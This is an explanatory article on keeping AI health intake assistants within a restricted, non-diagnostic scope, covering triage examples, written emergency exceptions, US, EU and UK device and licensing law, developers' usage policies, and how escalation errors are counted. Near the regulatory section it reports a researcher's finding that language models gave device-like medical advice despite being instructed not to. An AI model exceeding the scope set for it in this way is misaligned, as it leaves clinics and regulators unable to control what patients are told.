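# Keeping AI Health Assistants Within a Restricted Scope of Practice

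## What does it mean for a health assistant not to diagnose?

An AI health assistant is a program that exchanges messages with patients about their health in ordinary language. Some assistants answer medical questions directly. Many have the narrower job of intake, which means collecting a patient's symptoms and history before a clinician decides anything, and they may also book the appointment. The organisation that deploys an intake assistant often instructs it not to diagnose or advise. Those instructions set its scope of practice, the tasks that a person or system in health care may perform.

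Vanderbilt Health, a hospital system in Tennessee, began introducing an assistant of this kind in April 2026. A patient who selects "medical question" in the online portal can let the assistant ask a few follow-up questions, for example about a new symptom or a medication, and then draft a message to the care team. The patient can edit the draft, stop answering, or send their original wording. Vanderbilt says the tool "does not offer medical advice". Penn Medicine is trying out similar software from the startup K Health, which turns symptoms and history into a structured summary for the clinician (MedCity News, 2026).

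England's National Health Service (NHS) is going further with an AI tool in the NHS App. According to NHS England's *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times* (2026), the tool should reach more than 200,000 patients within a year and every user of the app by April 2028. It adapts its questions to the patient's answers, then either passes the information to clinicians or directs the patient to a family doctor, a pharmacy, a hospital emergency department or self-care advice. So the label "intake" covers both software that only takes notes and software that effectively decides where people go.

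### How an intake assistant is put together

The organisation deploying an intake assistant typically writes instructions that define its scope, and the software places them before every conversation. Vanderbilt also attaches its triage protocols, patient-routing rules and national nursing guidelines to each patient's question. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software looks up relevant documents and adds them to the model's input.

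A language model then writes the replies. Vanderbilt uses a general-purpose model from OpenAI, so very little about the model itself limits it to intake. With other instructions, it would discuss diagnoses at length.

Some developers add a guardrail, a separate check that inspects each message and blocks or rewrites it before the patient sees it. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) describe the one they built for g-AMIE, a restricted version of Google's experimental medical chatbot AMIE. It screens every reply for medical advice and can revise the reply up to three times per turn. They did not rely on instructions alone because worried patients press for an answer, and a model tuned to be helpful may give one.

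The last step is the handover to a human. In g-AMIE, a primary care physician receives the transcript, a structured note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and a draft message to the patient. The patient isn't told any of the diagnosis until the physician signs off. This arrangement is efficient because the physician can review the case later, when time allows, but it also means that nobody with medical training has looked at the case for some period after the last message.

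### One message, four replies

Suppose a 58-year-old woman tells a clinic's booking assistant that her jaw has ached since yesterday and she has been short of breath, and asks for an appointment on Thursday.

A sore jaw usually has an ordinary cause. In *Differential Diagnosis of Orofacial and Jaw Pain*, Abboud, Sella Tunis and colleagues (2026) name dental disease as the most common cause of pain in the face and mouth, and count disorders of the jaw joint among the most common causes outside the teeth. Doctors start treating the joint with a soft diet and a short course of painkillers. But Abboud and colleagues also warn that jaw pain on exertion, especially with breathlessness, sweating or nausea, may come from reduced blood flow to the heart, and they advise sending those patients to an emergency department immediately. Clinicians use the term "red flag" for a symptom or fact like this,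 which calls for urgent assessment whatever else is true. The patient has not mentioned whether her jaw hurts more on exertion, such as when she climbs the stairs.

The assistant could record both symptoms, book Thursday and tell her that a nurse will read her message. Even this modest-looking reply would leave her with a disposition, the outcome of triage, such as self-care, an appointment this week or an ambulance now. Triage means deciding how soon a patient needs care and from whom, without necessarily naming a condition. Here she would get Thursday because she asked for it and a slot was open, without anyone having decided that it was soon enough.

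It could instead ask whether she has any pain or tightness in her chest. The NHS's *Heart attack* page, reviewed in March 2026, tells people to call 999, the British emergency number, for chest pain that is spreading to the jaw, and 111, the telephone line for urgent problems, for sudden extra shortness of breath. If she says yes, the advice changes from calling 111 to calling 999 for an ambulance. A "no" doesn't rule out a heart attack, since an older page, the NHS's *Symptoms*, notes that some people having one feel breathless and have jaw pain without any chest pain. A careful assistant would go on to ask about the stairs.

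"Call an ambulance now" is an escalation, which means handing the patient to a human or sending them to more urgent care. The reply doesn't mention an illness, but it does tell a particular person what to do based on what she has just reported.

"This may be a heart attack" names a condition, even with the word "may." Developers differ on whether an assistant should ever write such a sentence. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) describes a clinic trial in which AMIE presented potential diagnoses to patients at the end of the chat, while a human supervisor monitored their safety. When an actor playing a patient asked the restricted g-AMIE about cancer, it declined to discuss specific possibilities. A decent argument for naming the danger is that a frightening reason might get a reluctant patient to call for help. It is hard to know whether it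 would, because *Triage Errors in Primary and Pre–Primary Care* (Nguyen, Meczner and colleagues, 2022) found little evidence on how closely people follow triage advice from either humans or software.

If the patient is having a heart attack and waits until Thursday, the clinic has under-escalated, meaning it arranged slower or less qualified care than she needed. If she has a strained jaw joint and a cold, and an ambulance comes, it has over-escalated, meaning it arranged faster or more intensive care than she needed. Researchers usually call these "under-triage" and "over-triage". Nguyen and colleagues explain that under-escalation can let a condition worsen, while over-escalation uses up scarce resources and can expose people to unnecessary investigations and treatments that carry their own risks. They think remote tools should lean towards caution, because software can't examine the patient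 or pick up cues from her face or manner, and often has no access to her medical history.

Researchers describe these errors with three measures:

- Sensitivity is the share of patients needing urgent care whom the assistant sends to urgent care.
- Specificity is the share of patients not needing urgent care whom the assistant does not send there.
- Positive predictive value is the share of the patients sent to urgent care who turn out to have needed it.

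An assistant that told everyone to call an ambulance would have perfect sensitivity and zero specificity, so neither figure means much without the other. Both also depend on a reference standard, which is the judgement or outcome researchers use to decide whether a triage decision was right.

### Three readings of "non-diagnostic"

A clinic that calls its assistant non-diagnostic could be promising that the assistant names no condition to the patient, that it gives no individualised medical advice, or that the software forms no clinical judgement at all. Individualised medical advice means a diagnosis or recommendation tailored to one patient's situation, as opposed to general health information. People easily confuse these promises, and the replies to the jaw-ache message show how much they differ.

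| Reply | Name no condition | Give no individualised advice | Form no clinical judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record the symptoms for a nurse to read | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed, if every message joins the same queue |
| "Any pain or tightness in your chest?" | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden, if her symptoms prompted the question |
| "Call an ambulance now" | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| "This may be a heart attack" | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

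A rule against naming conditions is the easiest to check, because a reviewer can search the transcripts for names of diseases. But it would still allow an assistant to tell a patient to take an aspirin and lie down, or to write "that doesn't sound serious, Thursday will be fine". That reassurance is probably the most dangerous sentence the assistant could send, and the search would miss it. A clinic that wants to limit its assistant to intake also needs to forbid treatment advice and reassurance.

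**Giving no individualised advice** does forbid those, which is presumably why developers favour it, but it also forbids too much. The definition that Vedadi and colleagues wrote for g-AMIE, for instance, counts a tailored referral as advice, and "call an ambulance now" seems to count as well.

One way to avoid diagnosing is to speak in generalities. A health service might print "People with jaw pain and breathlessness should call 999" on a public page as general information, but when an assistant sends it to this woman a minute after she described those symptoms, it is advice to her, and she would be right to take it that way. *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark for patient-facing health assistants, takes a similar but more careful approach. Its rules require an assistant that spots a risky combination of medicines to present this as educational context for the patient to discuss with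 their provider, not as a directive. That seems reasonable for a drug interaction, where there is usually time for the discussion, but a patient with a possible heart attack should not wait to talk to her provider.

This conflict has already appeared in simulations. In one of the g-AMIE consultations, an actor played a 47-year-old woman with a probable stomach ulcer who mentioned, near the end, that she had twice vomited something like coffee grounds. Such vomit can mean bleeding in the stomach, and doctors treat it as a reason for emergency assessment. The system replied that this could be a sign of "something significant" and added it to her record. When she followed up, it told her that it couldn't recommend further tests, that a doctor would review the conversation, and that instructions would arrive by email. The system behaved well by the terms of its scope, but its answer would have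 been worrying for a real patient at home, and more so the longer the doctor took to review the case.

An assistant that chooses its own next question can't truthfully be said to **form no clinical judgement**, although that is the most reassuring of the promises. g-AMIE, for example, starts with a broad history. Once it has enough for a preliminary list of possible diagnoses, it updates the list at every turn and uses it to choose the question that would best separate the candidates. It stops when its confidence in a diagnosis is high or it reaches a limit on turns. *DiagLink* (2026), a research system that links patients with physicians, also builds diagnostic hypotheses, which the patient doesn't see, and derives questions to distinguish between them. It then tells the patient that physicians will make the diagnosis. K Health's intake chatbot, as Vedadi and colleagues describe it, also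 generates a first list of diagnoses and possible treatments for clinicians to review. A clinic using any of these systems could honestly tell a patient that the assistant won't give her a diagnosis, even if it has given one to her clinician.

Even when an assistant doesn't write out a hidden list, asking about chest pain in response to a sore jaw makes sense only if something in the system connects jaw pain with heart problems. If the problem were in the jaw joint, it would be more useful to ask whether chewing hurts. Abboud and colleagues also flag giant cell arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries that can threaten eyesight, in people aged 50 and over who have a new headache or whose jaw aches with chewing. They want those patients seen the same day. An assistant that can ask only a few questions has to rank these possibilities, and how to rank them is a clinical matter. Vanderbilt's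 own description supports this, since its protocols are meant to have the model ask what a Vanderbilt nurse or access agent would ask.

A clinic can keep its promise that the assistant won't diagnose by having it ask everyone the same questions in the same order and send all the answers to one queue, as with a paper form. The people who write the questions and read the answers then make all the judgements. The drawback is that a woman with an aching jaw waits behind anyone who wrote in earlier about a travel vaccine, even though her case may be more urgent.

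A better objection is that urgency needs no diagnosis. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Triage and Navigation* (Shaw, Marjanovic and colleagues, 2026) describes triage at first contact with the NHS as often "concerned less with diagnosing conditions" than with establishing what a patient is asking for and where to direct them. The 111 service uses fixed algorithms that work through symptoms step by step, and these may send people to a higher level of care as a precaution when information is limited. A rule that sends exertional jaw pain with breathlessness to an emergency department would work even if the words "heart attack" appeared nowhere in the software. The objection is correct, and it explains why a non-diagnostic assistant can do triage. But it shows only that the assistant makes no diagnosis. Triage still involves judgement, because somebody decided that this pair of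 symptoms can't wait and the software applies that decision to the patient. Shaw and colleagues report that in current AI-supported triage the final decision remains subject to human review, but the steps before that review still involve judgement.

### Writing the exceptions down

If a ban on naming conditions is too weak, and a ban on forming clinical judgements rules out any assistant that adapts its questions, a clinic is left with something close to "no individualised advice". That rule works only with exceptions, which the clinic has to write down. Otherwise the model resolves the conflict between "do not advise" and "keep the patient safe" separately in each conversation, and the clinic finds out how only afterwards.

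*PatientAgentBench* limits the assistant to guidance that is educational rather than diagnostic, with one written exception of the right form. If a patient shows signs of a mental health crisis, the assistant must tell them how to reach a crisis line or the emergency services, whatever the conversation was about. This "non-negotiable safety requirement" has a trigger and a required action, and it takes priority over the rest of the scope. However, it covers suicidal thoughts and not physical symptoms such as an aching jaw.

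For the booking assistant, an exception might say that if a patient reports chest pain, or jaw or arm pain together with breathlessness, the assistant should stop booking, tell them to call the emergency number, and alert the duty nurse, without naming a condition. Each clause specifies something that the word "non-diagnostic" leaves open. The choice of symptoms also determines which errors the assistant will make. If the clinic requires chest pain before the assistant escalates, it will miss some heart attacks, but if it accepts any jaw pain with any breathlessness, it will send ambulances to people with toothache and asthma.

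No list of exceptions will be complete. Abboud and colleagues needed sixteen rows to set out the red flags for face and jaw pain alone, with actions ranging from an immediate trip to the emergency department to an expedited referral. A clinic will probably want to add a general clause covering anything else that appears to be an emergency, which gives some discretion back to the model. This seems acceptable as long as the clinic knows it has done so. The clinic can still rely mainly on the specific exceptions, because staff can read them, argue about them and test them one at a time.

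The same exceptions must also apply to the other parts of the system. A guardrail that uses a strict definition of advice would probably delete "call an ambulance now", even if the instructions told the model to write it. The handover also needs a fast route for emergencies. The physicians who supervised g-AMIE could either message the patient or request a follow-up consultation, and some later asked in interviews for a way to call an ambulance.

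## What do professional rules, device law and developers' policies allow?

A clinic writing exceptions for its assistant must work within existing rules. State licensing laws limit who may judge a patient's symptoms, device law covers some of the software that does so, and the company that supplies the language model adds its own conditions. Lawmakers wrote most of these rules before intake assistants existed, and the rules fit these assistants badly. In the US, for example, software can give a doctor a list of possible diagnoses with very little federal oversight, but it counts as a medical device if it tells a patient to call an ambulance.

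### What people may do

US states reserve the practice of medicine for licence holders and define it broadly. California's Business and Professions Code makes it an offence to diagnose or treat any physical or mental condition without a licence that covers the act. Section 2038 defines diagnosis to include "any undertaking by any method, device, or procedure whatsoever", paid or unpaid, to establish whether a person has a disorder.

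Read literally, California's definition of diagnosis covers a follow-up question about chest pain if it is asked to find out whether the woman with the aching jaw is having a heart attack. A court seems unlikely to go that far, since the same reading would cover a receptionist who asks a caller how bad the pain is. But the definition depends on the purpose of the inquiry and doesn't require anyone to name a disease to the patient, so an assistant that never names one could still be diagnosing.

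Nurses have worked close to this line for decades by following protocols, which are written sets of questions that match each pattern of answers to a next step for the caller. MedPro, a malpractice insurer, advises medical practices to leave telephone triage to clinically qualified staff who use up-to-date written protocols. Some state laws accept licensed practical nurses, who have shorter training, while others require registered nurses. A nurse following a protocol has less room for judgement but still has to choose the protocol that fits the complaint and notice when a caller sounds worse than the answers suggest.

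Medical assistants are the closest human match to an intake assistant. They take histories, measure blood pressure and answer the phone in American doctors' offices, usually without a licence. Their professional body, the American Association of Medical Assistants, defines triage as a conversation that calls for independent clinical judgement, and says medical assistants may not do it. They may ask physician-approved questions, write down the answers and relay the physician's reply. *The Role of the Medical Assistant in Your Office Practice*, from another insurer, The Doctors Company, similarly recommends that only physicians or qualified licensed staff, such as registered nurses and physician assistants, give advice by telephone.

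The law behind these positions is patchy. The American Medical Association (AMA) (2015) charted the rules state by state, with a column for triage calls, and found no Alaska statutes or case law on what medical assistants may do. However, an Alaska regulation barred physicians from delegating any professional responsibility that requires a licence. This is a familiar pattern, in which a medical assistant's scope comes mostly from limits on what the physician can delegate. The chart is old, so a clinic would need to check the rules in its own state.

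If a clinic held its software to the rule for medical assistants, the software could ask approved questions and pass the answers to a nurse, but it could not choose its next question based on what the last answer might mean. g-AMIE and similar systems do choose questions this way, so they already do more than medical assistants are allowed to do in a similar job.

England sets the limit differently. On the 111 telephone line, call handlers without clinical training answer first and follow a triage script on a screen. The script comes from decision support software, which supplies the questions and suggests a disposition. For the most urgent calls, a handler can arrange an ambulance before any clinician has spoken to the patient.

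This is possible partly because British law protects doctors' titles more than their activities. The Medical Act 1983 makes it an offence to pretend to be a registered doctor, but it has no general ban on telling people what to do about their symptoms. The safeguards are the clinicians who write the algorithm, the handlers' training, and the nurses and paramedics to whom handlers can pass a call. English practice therefore lets someone without a clinical licence reach a disposition, as long as qualified people have decided in advance which disposition follows from each set of answers. A fixed questionnaire on a phone could fit that arrangement with little change, but a language model that composes its own questions fits less well because nobody has approved them beforehand.

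### The US exemption for decision support

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the US, and software can be one. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress took some decision support out of the definition. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that the agency issued on 29 January, explains how it reads the exemption. A software function must meet all four of these criteria:

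- It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
- It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It enables that professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

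An assistant that works from typed messages satisfies the rules on inputs, and the FDA includes symptoms in the medical information those rules cover. Accepting photographs would change this, because the FDA counts an ordinary picture as a medical image once software analyses it for a medical purpose. A tool that assesses a photograph of a rash is therefore a device, regardless of who reads the result.

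A patient-facing assistant does not qualify for the exemption because its user is not a health care professional. The FDA defines a health care professional as someone licensed, registered or certified by a state or other governing body to administer health care, and it says that software giving recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device. This definition also seems to exclude software that guides uncertified call handlers, so an American version of the 111 service could not rely on the exemption either.

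The requirement for independent review is harder to meet. The FDA does not accept that a tool for a critical, time-sensitive decision can meet it, because the professional is unlikely to have time to examine the reasoning. It also cites automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated suggestions, which grows when people have to act fast. A frightened patient at home is even less able to review the reasoning than a hurried doctor, because the patient also lacks the training. One of the FDA's examples is a program that calculates insulin doses for a person with diabetes. It fails both because the user isn't a professional and because the decision is time-critical.

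The criteria apply to each function of a product separately. For the woman who wants an appointment on Thursday, they give this result:

| What the assistant does | Who receives it | Status in US device law |
|---|---|---|
| Books Thursday | The clinic | Not a device, since Congress excluded administrative software such as appointment scheduling |
| Summarises her symptoms | A clinician | Exempt if it meets all four criteria |
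| Lists possible diagnoses | A clinician | Exempt if the clinician has the time and information to review the reasoning |
| Warns the duty nurse of a possible heart attack | A nurse | Device |
| Tells her to call an ambulance | The patient | Device |

The warning to the nurse is a device function even though a professional receives it. The FDA gives the example of software that analyses a patient's information to detect a life-threatening condition, such as stroke or sepsis, and alerts a clinician. It counts as a device function because it gives a specific diagnostic output and supports a time-critical decision. Software that sorts patients with chronic low back pain into a recommended care pathway for a professional to review can fall outside FDA oversight, but the same software remains under oversight if the pain is acute and follows an injury.

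The emergency rule makes an intake assistant safer, but it also brings the assistant under device law. Booking a Thursday appointment without comment would count as administration, so a developer who wanted to avoid FDA regulation would have some reason to leave the emergency rule out.

In practice, the incentive is probably weak, because the FDA does not enforce device law against everything that meets the definition of a device. The January guidance doesn't mention symptom checkers, the programs that ask about symptoms and return possible conditions or advice on where to seek care. For tools aimed at patients, the agency refers developers to its older policies. One of these, on mobile medical applications, has for years listed software that the FDA does not intend to regulate actively. The list includes software that uses a checklist of symptoms to suggest possible conditions and advise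 when to see a provider, as well as questionnaires that recommend to users "the type of health care facility most appropriate to their needs".

So a symptom checker can legally be a device even though the FDA has chosen not to enforce the device requirements against it. This is less secure than an exemption because the agency can change its enforcement policy without going back to Congress. It is also unclear how far the entry on questionnaires extends. A reviewer can read every question in a questionnaire before any patient sees it, but cannot check a language model's output this way. The FDA says it will add examples as decision support for patients develops.

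Lawyers disagree about how much the FDA's policy changed in January. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) finds helpful clarifications but no fundamental deregulatory shift. JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026) calls the agency's activity that month a significant shift, and notes that on 7 January the FDA also withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software. Covington's reading seems more accurate for assistants that talk to patients. The main relaxation lets software give a clinician a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, so it doesn't apply to a tool that patients use without a clinician.

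The 29 January guidance still lists the withdrawn document on clinical evaluation among the policies that apply to patient tools, and it links to a copy held by an international forum of regulators. Developers may therefore be unsure how much clinical evidence the FDA would now ask for.

All of this assumes that software does what its maker intends. Gary Weissman, a physician and researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, told Penn LDI, the university's health policy institute, that language models produced device-like advice even when his team had instructed them not to. He says regulators could require better methods of holding a model to its approved use, or create a new kind of authorisation for generalised decision support. He thinks the broad authorisation would probably be easier than confining a model to one purpose, but says nobody yet knows how to ensure safety across so wide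 a range of tasks. He also suggests separate rules for clinicians and bystanders, because they need different things from the same software.

### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU's Medical Device Regulation classes software with a medical purpose as a device, whether or not the user is a professional. Under Rule 11, the device's class depends on the harm a wrong decision could cause. Software that supplies information for diagnostic or treatment decisions is at least class IIa, so an outside body must assess it. It moves to class IIb if the decision could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health, and to class III if the decision could cause death or irreversible harm.

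A program that only stores a patient's words and passes them on would normally fall outside these classes. An assistant that decides whether a patient with jaw pain can wait a few days for care could, on a strict reading, fall into the highest class, because a missed heart attack can kill. In the United States, a list of diagnoses is regulated when shown to a patient but not when shown to a doctor. The European approach avoids this inconsistency, but it also requires outside assessment of modest tools for clinicians.

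The EU's AI Act adds a second set of duties. It treats "emergency healthcare patient triage systems" as high-risk, so their providers must manage risks, keep logs and make human oversight possible. The phrase plainly covers software that ranks patients in an emergency department. It is less clear whether it covers a booking assistant that only occasionally has to handle an emergency, but software can also be high-risk if it needs outside assessment as a medical device. The duties for triage systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU institutions have since moved to delay them until December 2027.

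In the UK, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) also starts from the maker's stated purpose. Since 2023 it has held that a general-purpose language model with no medical claims is unlikely to be a medical device, but that one that a developer adapts or directs towards a medical purpose probably is. By that test, a clinic's triage assistant is likely to qualify even if the underlying model does not. The rules that Great Britain kept from an older EU directive place much medical software in the lowest class, where manufacturers declare their own compliance. The MHRA has said it intends to move riskier software into higher classes, and in September 2025 it set up a national commission to advise on regulating AI in health care.

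### American states move both ways

Several states have focused on software presented as a licensed professional. California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, extends the state's restrictions on professional titles to AI. Developers may not use terms or phrases, in advertising or in the product, that imply a licensed person is providing the care or advice. An intake assistant that introduces itself as "Nurse Amy" would break this law even if it only collects phone numbers. The law does not cover bad advice from an assistant that is accurately identified as software, although other laws might.

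Pennsylvania is making a similar argument in court. Since February 2026, a task force in its Department of State has been looking for chatbots that pose as licensed professionals, and in May the state sued Character.AI, a site where users talk to invented characters. *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI* (White, 2026) describes how a reporter repeated the state's investigation on five other sites (Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI). The reporter chose or created doctor characters, gave them hypothetical symptoms and asked for a diagnosis. Characters on all five sites supplied a false Pennsylvania medical licence number when prompted. False numbers are a key part of the state's case and are easy to prove, unlike claims about the quality of a chatbot's advice.

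Other states restrict AI therapy itself. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee, Vermont, Illinois and Nevada. The Illinois law, from August 2025, bars AI from making therapeutic decisions or conducting therapy with clients, but lets licensed therapists use it for administrative work such as scheduling. Clinics put a similar restriction on intake assistants, but breaking the law can bring a fine. The law also raises the problem of exceptions again, since a depressed patient may mention suicide while the assistant is taking a history.

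Utah, by contrast, began a pilot in January 2026 in which software from the startup Doctronic renews existing prescriptions for common medicines. A second pilot lets software write new prescriptions. According to TechSpot's *Utah will become first state to let AI examine patients* (2026), people with mild-to-moderate acne scan their face with a $4.99-a-month app from the startup Nolla Health and fill in a medical history. The software scores the acne and recommends one of eight approved topical treatments.

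Physician oversight decreases in stages during the year-long acne pilot. Physicians review the first 100 prescriptions before they reach a pharmacy. For the next 400 patients, the software sends prescriptions directly to the pharmacy, and physicians check them afterwards in weekly batches. After that, a physician reviews at least 10% of prescriptions once a month.

This is a sensible order for widening a scope, but the numbers suit a low-risk drug. If 100 prescriptions in a row contain no serious error, the usual statistical rule of thumb says the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%. After 500, it could be about 0.6%. That may be good enough for creams whose side effects, according to Nolla's chief executive, amount to irritation or dryness, but in software that decides which patients with chest symptoms can wait, a 0.6% error rate could mean many missed heart attacks.

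Utah can relax its own professional rules for a pilot, but it cannot waive federal device law. An app that analyses a photograph and recommends a drug to a patient is a device under the FDA's criteria on two grounds.

A model bill, the AI Clinical Services Act, would take Utah's approach much further. It would let a state license a company as a health care provider that delivers services through AI, including AI that diagnoses, treats, triages or prescribes with no human reviewing the individual case. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) describes the bill, which the Cicero Institute, a policy group founded by Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, wrote for state legislatures. Legislators introduced earlier versions in Idaho and Iowa in 2026, and neither passed.

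Its procedure favours the applicant. The state has 90 days to decide, and if it misses the deadline, the company receives a provisional two-year licence based on its own sworn statement. The company moves to a full licence when its performance matches that of a reasonably prudent human provider. After that, regulators could adopt a rule that materially restricts an AI provider's scope of practice only if two-thirds of an advisory board appointed by the governor agreed. Such a law would make it hard for a state to impose the restriction that clinics now choose for themselves.

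### The terms that come with the model

A clinic that builds on another company's language model also agrees to the developer's rules. OpenAI's usage policies forbid "tailored advice that requires a license" unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. This is close to the "no individualised advice" reading of a restricted scope and leaves the same gap. Vanderbilt's assistant, which runs on an OpenAI model and drafts messages for a care team, is well within the rule. An assistant that tells a patient at two in the morning that her jaw problem can wait until Thursday probably breaks it, because no professional will see the case before she acts on the advice.

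OpenAI sets a similar limit on ChatGPT Health, which it launched in January 2026. The product lets people connect medical records and wellness apps and ask questions about them. OpenAI describes it as support for medical care and says it is not intended for diagnosis or treatment. This statement matters legally because regulators in the US and Europe look first at a product's intended purpose. It is much less useful for predicting how ChatGPT Health will respond when someone uploads a blood test and asks whether to worry.

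Anthropic's usage policy treats health care as a high-risk use. For consumer-facing products, it requires a qualified professional to review the output before it is final, and the business to disclose that it is using AI. If applied strictly to intake, the review requirement would delay even an instruction to call an ambulance immediately until a professional had read it.

Anthropic's constitution, which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, resolves that case differently. It lets a business restrict what Claude will help with, but Claude should still do certain things for users whatever the business has instructed. These include pointing them to emergency services or basic safety information when life is at risk, and telling them what it can't help with so that they can look elsewhere. If a clinic instructed Claude to "never give advice of any kind", Claude would therefore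 still respond in an emergency, as Anthropic intends.

Under OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, a model that notices signs of imminent harm during a conversation should alert the user. In both documents, the duty begins only when the model recognises the danger. That is easy enough if a patient writes that he can't breathe and his lips are blue. It is harder if he mentions a sore jaw and asks for an appointment on Thursday, because the model has to ask another question before it can recognise an emergency. A clinic that relies on the developer's default instead of writing its own list of red flags depends on the model's judgement in the hardest cases.

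### The dispute over the restriction

The AMA, the largest association of American physicians, wants to keep the restriction. In *Who can be licensed as a physician?*, from November 2026, it answers "Not AI". The policy distinguishes AI as a tool that supports health care from the practice of medicine. Members had pressed the association on the issue for a year. The handbook for the AMA (2026) annual meeting lists one resolution on "Prohibiting the Independent Practice of Medicine by Artificial Intelligence" and another on AI's scope of practice. *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Owens, 2026) reports an August framework in which the association insists that doctors remain central to patient care.

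One argument for this position concerns trust. Philip Bernard, a physician who chairs the Texas Medical Association's committee on health technology, warns in the association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert* that replacing a physician's decisions with autonomous software will lead to "the breakdown of the patient-physician relationship". His prediction may be right, but many people who write to a clinic's booking assistant have no relationship with a particular physician.

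The argument from accountability is better. As Nonalgorithmic argues, a medical licence binds a person whom a board can examine, discipline and ask to explain a choice. Under the Cicero bill, the licence would bind a company, which a state could fine or strip of its licence. But software would have made the decision, and the only physician involved, a medical director, would not automatically be professionally liable for it.

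In an October liability brief, the AMA proposes that developers answer for what they design, health systems for where and how they use it, and physicians for the judgement they can meaningfully exercise. Suppose an intake assistant makes a bad booking on Monday night and a doctor first opens the transcript on Wednesday. The doctor had no chance to prevent the mistake, so under this proposal the clinic that set the assistant's scope, and perhaps the developer, would have to answer for it.

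However, there is evidence that software has become very good at diagnosis. In *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, King and Nori (2025) announced that Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, had solved up to 85% of difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, more than four times the rate of a group of experienced physicians. The system worked through each case step by step, asking questions and ordering tests, and it reached correct diagnoses more cost-effectively than the physicians. But the physicians worked without reference materials, which made the task harder for them than ordinary practice.

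If those results carry over to practice, the restriction harms some patients. An assistant that may only tell a patient that a nurse will read her message could be better than the nurse at assessing her symptoms. The harm is greatest at night or where appointments are weeks away, because the patient can't see a doctor instead. Physicians also have an income to protect. The Cicero bill makes this accusation openly when it says that oversight should not serve the economic interests of the traditional professions. Nonalgorithmic replies that the bill's cap on damages and its two-thirds rule serve the economic interests of AI companies just as plainly.

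The Microsoft study is limited evidence about intake because MAI-DxO could order tests and see the results, whereas a booking assistant has only a few typed sentences from someone who may leave out important details. The score also counts correct diagnoses, but a triage system can name the wrong illness and still send the patient to the right place, or name the right one too late to help. At its best, MAI-DxO still misdiagnosed about 15% of cases, and a clinic would want to know how many of those patients the system would have sent home.

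The AMA and Cicero are also closer than the AMA's headline suggests. According to Nonalgorithmic, the AMA published a framework in October for AI that takes on clinical functions, on the principle that "clinical authority should be earned through evidence". The framework uses the word "licensure", which a footnote defines as permission for a system to work in a defined clinical capacity, not a licence to practise medicine. So the AMA accepts that software may take over some clinical tasks. It differs from Cicero mainly on the burden of proof. The AMA would have the developer show that a system works before its scope widens, while the Cicero bill would grant a provisional licence to a company whose application the state had failed to review in time.

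On that question the AMA seems to have the better case, at least for triage. Triage mistakes are rare, so a short trial can miss them, and a fine afterwards does little to make up for the serious harm they can cause. High scores in diagnosis are a good reason to run trials that could justify widening an assistant's scope, but they don't show that a particular clinic's assistant, running on a general-purpose model with its own instructions, would score as well.

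Under either side's argument, an intake assistant can speak up in an emergency. Nobody expects a bystander to have a medical licence before telling someone who is short of breath to call an ambulance. Weissman told Penn LDI that a bystander could reasonably do many of the things the models suggested in his simulated emergencies, such as giving chest compressions after a cardiac arrest or naloxone after an opioid overdose.

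## How are under-escalation and over-escalation counted?

An assistant that is allowed to tell patients to call an ambulance will sometimes tell those who don't need one (over-escalation) and sometimes fail to tell those who do (under-escalation). Using the same records, a developer and a critic could correctly calculate and publish under-escalation rates more than thirty times apart because they divided by different totals.

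### The same errors over different totals

In an invented example, a clinic's assistant, A, handles 10,000 contacts, of which 300 are true emergencies. It escalates 1,500 contacts, including 285 of the emergencies. It therefore misses 15 emergencies and escalates 1,215 contacts that didn't need it.

| Error rate | Calculation | Assistant A | Same as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under-escalation, per emergency | 15 ÷ 300 | 5% | 100% − sensitivity |
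| Under-escalation, per contact | 15 ÷ 10,000 | 0.15% | |
| Under-escalation, per person not escalated | 15 ÷ 8,500 | 0.18% | |
| Over-escalation, per non-emergency | 1,215 ÷ 9,700 | 12.5% | 100% − specificity |
| Over-escalation, per escalation | 1,215 ÷ 1,500 | 81% | 100% − positive predictive value |

For a patient having a heart attack, the relevant figure is the 5%, which is the chance that the assistant misses her. The 0.15% mostly reflects how rare emergencies are. An assistant that never escalated anyone would miss all 300 emergencies but under-escalate only 3% of contacts, so its maker could advertise it as 97% safe. Nguyen and colleagues cite a review of out-of-hours telephone triage in which the safety rate also depended on which patients were counted. Triage was safe for 97% of all patients, 89% of patients with urgent problems and 46% of those in high-risk groups.

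The gap is just as wide for over-escalation. A sends one in eight of the people with colds or toothache to urgent care, but four in five of all the people it sends there don't need urgent care.

The same choice of denominator arises in trauma care, where hospitals decide whether to call a full team of specialists to meet an injured patient. Holmberg, Mani and colleagues (2022), in *Trauma triage criteria as predictors of severe injury*, studied 626 patients at six Swedish hospitals. The criteria for the highest alert missed 47 of the 163 severely injured patients, an undertriage rate of 28.8%. The Cribari matrix method, a common convention, instead divides those 47 by the 421 patients who had no alert, which gives 11.2%.

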